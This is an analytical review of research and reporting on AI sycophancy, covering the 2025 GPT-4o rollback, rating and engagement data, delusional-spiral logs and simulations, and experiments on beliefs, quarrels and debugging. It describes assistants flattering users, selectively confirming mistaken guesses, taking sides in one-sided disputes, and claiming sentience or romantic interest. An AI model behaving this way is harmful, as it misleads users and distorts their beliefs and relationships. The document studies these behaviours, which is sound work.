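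One overall figure for sycophancy can therefore be misleading. Gemini models were the most sycophantic in an earlier test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. None of the experiments here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the older percentages are a poor guide to these models because results differ so much even within a generation. To show that a new model doesn't mirror its users, a company would have to report how its answers change when the user's views do, both in the app and through the API, and with memory switched on.

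## Deployed assistants: ratings, return visits and the GPT-4o update

The companies that run AI assistants know which answers millions of people liked and whether those people came back the next day. They publish little of this data, but OpenAI explained how it uses such records after a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. That episode and Anthropic's analyses of real conversations suggest that users' approval favours excessive agreement in practice, but it is much less certain that mirroring keeps people coming back.

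### How the GPT-4o update reached users

OpenAI prepares such an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining the promising ones. This time they included fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded in its longer post-mortem, published on 2 May, that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

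Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare results between groups of users given different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

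The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release checks tested for it. The checks it did have gave good results, and the company gave those results more weight than its testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was giving unearned praise. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

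That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older model to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that the company also considered too sycophantic.

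OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to take its expert testers more seriously. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also planned to offer several personalities, since one default can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. That lets users choose a candid assistant, but also one that agrees with them.

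### What approval had to do with it

OpenAI used user approval twice in the GPT-4o update, first as a reward during training and again when deciding which version to release. Choosing the best-liked of a handful of candidates is best-of-N selection applied to whole models rather than to single responses.

Employees who examined HH afterwards told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published explanation, writing that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but that several changes may have contributed. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Isolating the effect of the thumbs reward would require training the same update without it, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

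The explanation fits the theory, in which a reward for accuracy can outweigh a preference for agreement. If the developer weakens that reward, the preference can outweigh it instead, even if users like agreement no more than before. A developer can therefore make a model sycophantic by adding a signal that is useful in most other respects. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

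User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described its training in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, people involved in the training attribute much of the model's popularity to comparisons in which ChatGPT users picked the better of two answers. Users saw such comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on users' choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing these choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the result.

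The episode is better evidence about sycophancy than about mirroring, because a model that praises everyone treats all its users alike. But OpenAI also said that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. If so, an angry user and a despondent one would have got different answers, each matching the user's mood. Reinforcing someone's doubts is also closer to self-verification than to flattery. OpenAI hasn't said how often this happened, and it published no flip test of the update.

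### Where Claude agrees too much

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, so it doesn't show how common excessive agreement is in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates this for one assistant. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company kept about 639,000 from different users and found that in 6% of them, users asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. It then used a language model to assess whether Claude had been sycophantic.

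Claude was judged to have been sycophantic in 9% of the conversations in which users asked for guidance, or about 0.5% of the whole sample. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

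If the other person had also consulted Claude, it might have taken their side as well, as models did with the paired Reddit conflicts in ELEPHANT. Anthropic couldn't check this because it had only one side of each story. Its figures indicate where mirroring is most likely but don't measure it.

Users objected to what Claude had said in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user objected and 9% of those where they didn't. Part of this difference may come from how Anthropic measured sycophancy. One criterion was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which it can fail only if the user challenges it.

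Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. At the overall rates, though, six more objections per hundred conversations would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point, so the extra pushback can't explain much unless it has an unusually large effect in these conversations. Users' one-sided accounts are a more plausible reason. Claude can usually compare a claim about a medicine with what it knows, but it has no independent information about a user's husband.

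Anthropic then built artificial conversations around the ways people had pushed back and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a stress test on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test replayed real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, so the new model had to change course partway through. This selection also favoured Opus 4.7, because some of the earlier failures were probably due to chance and would not have recurred on a second attempt. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

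### Whether users reward it with good ratings

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users' ratings of Claude favoured this kind of agreement. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions on the user's behalf. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. When Claude reinforced doubtful beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing falsehoods.

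The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with each of the three kinds of risk. Ratings were also above average when the conversation contained signs that the user had come to believe something false, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its judgement in ways they often regretted.

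That contrast is more informative than the average. People who regret sending a message Claude wrote for them know that something went wrong, but people who have just accepted a false theory about their neighbours may feel that Claude has helped them see the truth. Like the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news, users can't penalise an error they haven't discovered.

The high ratings don't prove that users were rewarding the agreement itself. Only a small minority of conversations get a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. The categories also cover more than agreement. For example, someone who asks Claude to write every text to their girlfriend is giving up a decision, even if Claude doesn't share their opinion of her. Differences in topic don't seem to explain the result, because the researchers found the same pattern across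 topics.

A company can still keep users' approval from dominating training. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful deference, then selected among them with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of harmful answers. The reward model didn't show the preference that the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either. OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have done more to limit such deference before the April update weakened that signal.

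### Whether it makes conversations longer

A long conversation takes more of a user's time than a one-click rating, and companies that sell companionship have an obvious interest in long conversations. Irvine and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on conversation length can lengthen conversations. Their app, Chai, offered chatbots that played friends, mentors and fictional characters. They used best-of-N sampling to choose replies, based partly on how likely each was to keep users talking.

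In randomised tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot and no reward model. More training data helped a great deal, and with 24 million examples even the smallest GPT-2 reward model tested lengthened conversations by about 50%. But the researchers didn't measure whether the selected replies agreed with users more. A reply can also keep someone talking by ending on a question, flirting or leaving a story unfinished.

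In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the content of very long conversations. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Some logs came from a support group and others from cases journalists had covered. The researchers dropped logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common such cases are or how chatbots treat most people.

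A language model labelled the messages and marked more than 70% of the chatbots' replies as sycophantic according to one figure in the paper, or more than 80% according to another. The definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has said, which a good listener also does, so these figures sound worse than they are. Such summaries appeared in 36% of replies. More worryingly, 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by telling someone that an insight could be worth billions.

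Some of the chatbots' behaviour looks like mirroring. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply it was sentient. Users' beliefs about the chatbot and the chatbot's claims about itself could therefore reinforce each other.

Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users that their ideas had grand significance. Moore and colleagues controlled for how far into the conversation each message came, but they couldn't establish the direction of causation. The chatbot's declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already talking for hours may be more likely to prompt them.

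### Whether it brings people back

Longer conversations don't necessarily mean more frequent ones. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined the records of Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran before ChatGPT. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer of them, and those who returned most often had shorter ones. A company could therefore make each visit longer and still end up with fewer visits. On Chai, longer conversations came with an increase of more than 30% in retention, which Irvine and colleagues measured by following groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The results are compatible because the Zo study compared different kinds of people, while Chai randomly assigned people to different chatbots.

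The only public evidence on return visits to a sycophantic general assistant comes from the HH test. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because nobody has published how much return visits rose or how long the increase lasted. OpenAI had also been trying to improve HH at science and coding, so people may have come back because it was more useful. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

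Frequent use can also be a bad sign. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, extended daily use was associated with worse wellbeing. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, and unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, a company that rewards daily use can't assume that it is rewarding what benefits users.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, could have been a clearer test because it was less validating. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Turley evidently worried that the new manner was losing OpenAI users, but he also said the company was under more competitive pressure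 than ever before. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides validation, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that separate their effects.

A small group did stay loyal to GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that newer models didn't understand them in the same way. Such attachment can clearly last, but the number of people who stayed is weak evidence of what the other 99.9% would have chosen if both models had been equally easy to use.

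There is public evidence that users approve of excessive agreement in the moment, and weaker evidence that it is associated with longer conversations. The only evidence on return visits is one unpublished test of a model that also had several other changes, and there is almost no evidence on retention over months. None of this evidence comes from comparing users of a mirroring assistant with users of an equally warm and capable one that kept the same opinions for everybody. OpenAI and its competitors could run that comparison on their own users at little cost.

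### Users who resent it and users who want it

Average ratings can hide strong disagreement among users. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the largest Reddit forum on ChatGPT. The posts date from July to December 2025, after the April update but during the change to GPT-5. About 9.5% of the discussions were negative about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 10% were positive.

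These percentages are rough. The researchers searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and used a dictionary of emotional words to classify the results, so a sarcastic "wonderful" might count as praise. People who post on a ChatGPT forum also aren't typical users. The comments themselves are more useful, because in them people explain what they liked and disliked.

Some users just found the praise tiresome and learned to skip the first line of every answer. Others had relied on it. One had been convinced that a project would succeed, lost all motivation after realising that ChatGPT praised everything, and could no longer tell what was real. A startup founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported those too. Several users had worked out something like a flip test, asking the same question in different ways or pretending to be somebody else.

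People who valued the validation often described trauma, loneliness or low self-esteem. A mental health practitioner argued that GPT-4o went beyond compliments by acknowledging how hard it had been for people to seek help. This kind of support need not be sycophantic, since an assistant can recognise someone's courage without endorsing their plan. The comments don't always make clear whether people missed the recognition or the endorsement when the model changed.

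Around 8% of the discussions were about instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable. One user recommended that people hide their own view, for example by asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of asking whether a banana had caused an allergic reaction. The economics of yes men leads to the same advice for bosses, with the same drawback that the person asking has to leave out information an honest adviser could use.

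### Is too much agreement bad for business?

The GPT-4o update seems to suggest that the market corrects the problem. OpenAI was embarrassed and within days withdrew the candidate version that users had liked best, and some of the Reddit users moved to Claude, Gemini or Grok because they no longer trusted ChatGPT's praise. By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

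But the same update had won its A/B test. One possible reason is that people enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, which a short test would miss. Another is that the test included users of all kinds, while the backlash came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Many people who saw the soggy cereal answer were also onlookers, who judge flattery more harshly than its recipient does. OpenAI hasn't said whether overall use fell that weekend, so most users may still have liked the model when the company withdrew it.

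People also push back only against behaviour they notice. Readers in Rehani and colleagues' studies distrusted obsequious chatbots but hardly minded uncritical agreement, so commercial pressure should remove obsequiousness more reliably than uncritical agreement.

Competition makes agreement easier to notice because users can put the same question to a rival assistant, as some of the Reddit users did. It also lets users who want criticism switch to a blunter model and those who want validation look for another GPT-4o. Assistants could then divide their users, much as slanted newspapers divide their readers, by whether they want to hear that they are wrong.

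## Effects on what users believe and do

Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and mentions it to an assistant three times, and each time the assistant agrees. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how much more readily the assistant agrees with true claims than with false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × P(assistant agrees | claim true) / P(assistant agrees | claim false)

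Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If she thinks the assistant is twice as likely to agree when the claim is true as when it is false, each agreement doubles her odds. Three agreements bring them to 12 to 1, which makes her 92% sure. But if the assistant would have agreed either way, its agreement is no evidence, and she should still be 60% sure.

Real assistants fall somewhere in between. Suppose an assistant's honest judgement would endorse 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, but half the time it agrees regardless. It then agrees with 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. A user who starts out 60% sure of a claim should be only 76% sure after three separate agreements. A user who doesn't know about the habit will instead become 92% sure, and another who starts out 60% sure of the opposite will become 92% sure of that after three agreements. Both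 users reason correctly, but they wrongly assume that every agreement reflects the assistant's judgement.

Mirroring could change users' beliefs in this way. Experiments suggest that something similar happens to real people, although most of these experiments compare extreme versions of a chatbot and measure beliefs only minutes after the conversation.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

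Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as biased sampling of evidence. When a user mentions a hypothesis, h*, an unbiased assistant would reply with examples drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with examples one would expect to see if h* were true, and these can all be accurate. The user therefore receives data from p(d | h*) but thinks they come from p(d | truth).

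They prove that such examples leave the average belief across users unchanged, although each user grows more certain. This is possible because users become certain of different things. Suppose everyone is 60% sure of a claim, and 60% of them put it to the assistant while the rest put the opposite. After enough examples, about 60% will be certain that the claim is true and 40% certain that it is false, whatever the facts are.

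To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They asked 557 participants to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that followed the rule.

The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two will take 8-10-12 as confirmation, although it fits both rules. Learning that 2-8-14 also fits the actual rule would show them that the guess is wrong.

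| Sequences the participants saw | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict their guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit their guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one with instructions to confirm every guess. In another group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show, 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have hindered participants more than the praise did.

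The difference between participants shown sequences chosen to fit their guess and those shown sequences chosen to contradict it could easily be due to chance (p = .143). It may have been small partly because 2-8-14 contradicts "up by two" but still suggests rising numbers, so participants could move from one wrong guess to another. Participants shown random sequences did much better, though Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison and more people dropped out of that group. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if a sixth of the random group dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

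The typical participant spent five minutes on the puzzle and had no reason to care about the answer. GPT-5.1 may also have treated a player's stated guess as a request to illustrate it. Batista and Griffiths list this kind of instruction-following as a possible cause of the behaviour, alongside RLHF, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two. It shows that an ordinary assistant's choice of evidence can mislead people, but not that training for approval caused that choice.

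### Spirals in simulated rational users

In a long conversation, a user's growing confidence also affects what she says next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false answer to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of the two answers as her opinion, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.

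The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and updates by Bayes' rule, so each report multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one, she is over 99% sure of the false answer, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

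With an honest chatbot, this happens by bad luck in fewer than 1% of conversations. It happens in half of conversations when π is 1, and the simulations showed a clear increase even when π was 0.1. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level of π. The feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies therefore adds to the harm done by the false statements.

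A chatbot that reports only true evidence causes fewer spirals but still causes some. If the user states the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a fully sycophantic chatbot will always report that piece. If she states the true answer, she hears support for the false one only 16% of the time. While she is undecided, the average is 40%, the same as with an honest chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, most of what she hears supports it, even though most of the evidence supports the true one.

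Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π as the conversation goes on. She spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the sycophancy became obvious and she stopped relying on the chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this user more likely to spiral, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than invention. Warnings to real users may fail for similar reasons. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions the New York Times covered, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

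Chandra and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. The bound applies only to people in the simulated user's position, who hear about the question from nobody else and treat every reply as fresh evidence. A friend or a newspaper would give them evidence that the chatbot hadn't selected. Most people also start out strongly doubting that they live in a false universe, as Torres came to believe, and the paper acknowledges that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. The simulations are good evidence that a spiral doesn't require foolishness or illness, but they can't be used to estimate how many people spiral, and neither can the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people whom chatbots had harmed.

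### Political views and self-ratings

Agreement from a chatbot also shifts real people's opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, described by PsyPost, with a total of 3,285 participants. In the first, people rated their attitude to gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then rated both again. The chatbot was instructed to affirm some participants' views and question those of others, while a control group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

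Talking with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots reduced both, which fits Eder and colleagues' finding that opinions moved more when the model disagreed. Unlike Eder and colleagues' experiment, this one had a control group, made up of people who talked about pets.

In the third experiment, some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots presented facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain users' views were, while validation accounted for the effect on how much users enjoyed the chatbot. Approval signals therefore directly reward validation, the part of sycophancy that does less to change people's politics. This is only mildly reassuring, because an assistant that takes the user's side will usually give one-sided reasons for doing so.

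Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. As in the Bayesian example, they mistakenly treated agreement as independent evidence when the chatbot had instructions to agree. They can't have dismissed disagreement entirely, since it still moderated their views.

Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can change a user's self-image, but the effect may not last or may depend on the topic. Participants' self-ratings didn't rise in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of personal advice. One would also expect flattery to raise self-ratings generally, and such a rise doesn't show whether assistants entrench people's low opinions of themselves.

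### Who was in the wrong

When a user asks about a quarrel, a change in the user's view can also affect the other person involved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) measured how often 11 models affirm users' actions, then tested how such affirmation affects people.

Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions at a rate 49 percentage points higher than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as a ratio instead, with models "49 percent more likely" to affirm. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of the answers that took a clear position, compared with 39% for humans, which is a gap of 48 points, or 2.2 times as often.

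The other two sets of prompts have no ordinary human baseline. One consisted of Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by construction. The models affirmed 51% of these posts. The other set consisted of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and the models affirmed 47% of them. The headline number is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49.

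The percentages for general advice also leave out most of the answers, because a language model classified them as neutral or only implicitly approving. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), models explicitly approved of the user's action in 25% of all answers to these requests and explicitly disapproved in 3%. Humans approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The models approved about twice as often as humans, but the difference in disapproval was larger, with humans disapproving about six times as often as the models.

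Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared the effects of approval and disapproval. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of a Reddit post whom readers had blamed but GPT-4o had cleared, and read a reply that took one side or the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how far ratings after approval differed from ratings after disapproval, on seven-point scales:

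| Rating | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.55 to +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.04 to −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.47 to +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 to +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 to +0.96 | +0.61 |

Judging by the confidence intervals, people with real conflicts felt more in the right by about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and were less willing to make amends by about 0.25, a small one. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval and 50% after approval. Nobody checked whether participants with real conflicts later apologised.

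Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (human or AI) made a detectable difference to these judgements. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. In the live conversations, the approving chatbot mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies. This is another one-sided selection of evidence, and it may explain part of the effect.

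Cheng and colleagues describe these effects as distortions of judgement. That description is easier to defend for the imagined conflicts than for the real ones, because they deliberately selected real conflicts in which either side could have a point, and no independent reader assessed who was at fault. They instructed the approving chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some people who felt more in the right after approval may have been right, and some who apologised after disapproval may not have been at fault.

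The comparison with a condemning chatbot also makes it hard to tell which chatbot changed people's minds, because participants rated themselves only afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic advice didn't make people blame the other person more than neutral advice did. The condemning chatbot may therefore have caused most of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. Or users may take neutrality for approval, as they often did when Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies. In both cases, an assistant that declines to take sides may leave users about as convinced of their innocence as a flattering one would.

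### Novices with wrong ideas

In technical work, researchers can check whether the user was right. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs, each of which trained a simple predictive model and contained four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot's help. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other.

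Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the model's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The second result was not distinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots about mistaken ideas at similar rates, but they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. One student received irrelevant code that matched a wrong diagnosis, then spent several rounds trying to make it run.

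The students held about the same number of correct beliefs whichever chatbot they used, but only the corrective chatbot weakened their confidence in wrong ideas. Students who used AI often in daily life seemed to suffer less from sycophancy, though 24 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

When interviewers asked about differences between the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students didn't mention anything related to agreement. Some thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions. Ratings of helpfulness and reliability didn't differ detectably between the chatbots, though the sample was small. One student rejected a correct warning about overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), then rated the chatbot low for reliability because it had insisted. If students like these supplied the thumbs-up ratings used in training, those ratings would do little to discourage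 the sycophancy that ruined their work, and would sometimes penalise correct warnings.

The large gap in performance depends on the study's design. The researchers encouraged students to ask about their own theories, because in pilot tests the two chatbots behaved similarly when people just asked what was wrong with the code. A novice who asks an open question may therefore avoid much of the harm.

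### The case that chatbots correct people

Other evidence suggests that chatbots make users' beliefs more moderate and more accurate. In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations. All nudged people away from the extremes and towards views closer to those of experts, although Grok steered towards the centre-right. MediaCat UK suggests this is partly because chatbots learn from sources such as Wikipedia, whose articles tend to reflect a consensus.

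UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis "at best, questionable" and objects to its claims about both social media and chatbots. Even if the analysis is sound, it describes where chatbots steer a conversation and doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

A chatbot can also mirror its users and still be more moderate than they are. Suppose political opinions run from −10 to +10, and users at −8 and +8 get answers at −3 and +3. Each answer leans towards the user who asked but is more moderate than what that user believes. Whether the users become more moderate depends on whether they notice the difference or just hear that the assistant is on their side. The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. *AI Pandering*, an audit of political conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, documents chatbots adopting the user's framing, which they could do even if their conclusions stayed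 near the centre.

The evidence about factual knowledge is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight voters got information from chatbots around the 2024 general election. In its tests, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The model in that experiment argued against what participants believed, so the result does not show what a chatbot will do when a user would prefer it to agree.

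These results make it implausible that talking to a chatbot generally leaves people worse informed. They are compatible with the sycophancy experiments because the tasks differ. When someone looks up a party's policy, the model probably has the information they want, and they may not have revealed a view. A person describing a quarrel has revealed which side they are on, and the model has only their account to go by.

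### Instructed and ordinary chatbots

Most of these experiments produced sycophancy by instructing a chatbot to agree, so their relevance depends on how closely ordinary assistants resemble these chatbots. In the number puzzle, GPT-5.1 without special instructions had nearly the same effect as a chatbot that deliberately confirmed each guess. Cheng and colleagues had ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply in the conversations about real conflicts. These models approved of the user about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. Hall and Hart found that a default chatbot affected people in much the same way as a validating one.

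In the debugging experiment, by contrast, the corrective chatbot was GPT-4.1 with no instruction to challenge the user. Another model used a list of the planted errors to identify the student's misconceptions and passed them to GPT-4.1, which usually corrected them. So the same sort of assistant that approves of a user's conduct in a quarrel may correct a programming mistake, at least if the mistake has been identified for it. A real assistant has to find the mistake by itself, so removing its sycophancy would probably make less difference than the 45-point gap in the students' results.

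None of these comparisons involves the newest models, and none isolates approval as the cause.

How long the effects last is even less certain. Rathje and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues all measured people straight after one or two short sessions. A user who feels vindicated may reconsider after talking to her sister the next day, or may go back to the assistant and describe the argument that followed. Even Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study didn't test whether sycophancy gradually entrenches a particular false belief, as the simulations predict.

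## Training signals that reward warranted disagreement

If training on user approval rewards agreement too much, developers can reward it less, but they can easily overdo this because much of what people tell an assistant is true or is theirs to decide. Researchers have tried changing who judges the answers, when they judge them, what the score measures and which examples the model learns from. Several of these changes make models agree less with mistaken users, but few of the experiments checked how the models then responded to users who were right.

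### Two ways to be wrong

When a user makes a claim, there are four possible outcomes, and two of them are errors:

| | Assistant agrees | Assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Warranted agreement | Over-correction |
| User is wrong | Sycophancy | Warranted disagreement |

Suppose 80% of the claims users make are right, and an assistant agrees with 95% of the right claims and 50% of the wrong ones. Its developer then penalises all agreement, strongly enough to divide the odds of agreeing by nine. Agreement with wrong claims falls from 50% to 10%, but agreement with right claims also falls, from 95% to 68%. A test that contains only mistaken users would measure only the first change, so the penalty would look like a large improvement.

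| Errors per 100 claims | No penalty | Penalty on all agreement | Penalty only where the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Over-correction | 4 | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 28 | 6 |

The blanket penalty doubles the number of errors. It would be worthwhile only if a sycophantic error did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an over-correction. That may be true for users with delusions, but probably not for a patient who has correctly remembered which drug she is allergic to. The targeted penalty is much better, but somebody has to know which claims are wrong.

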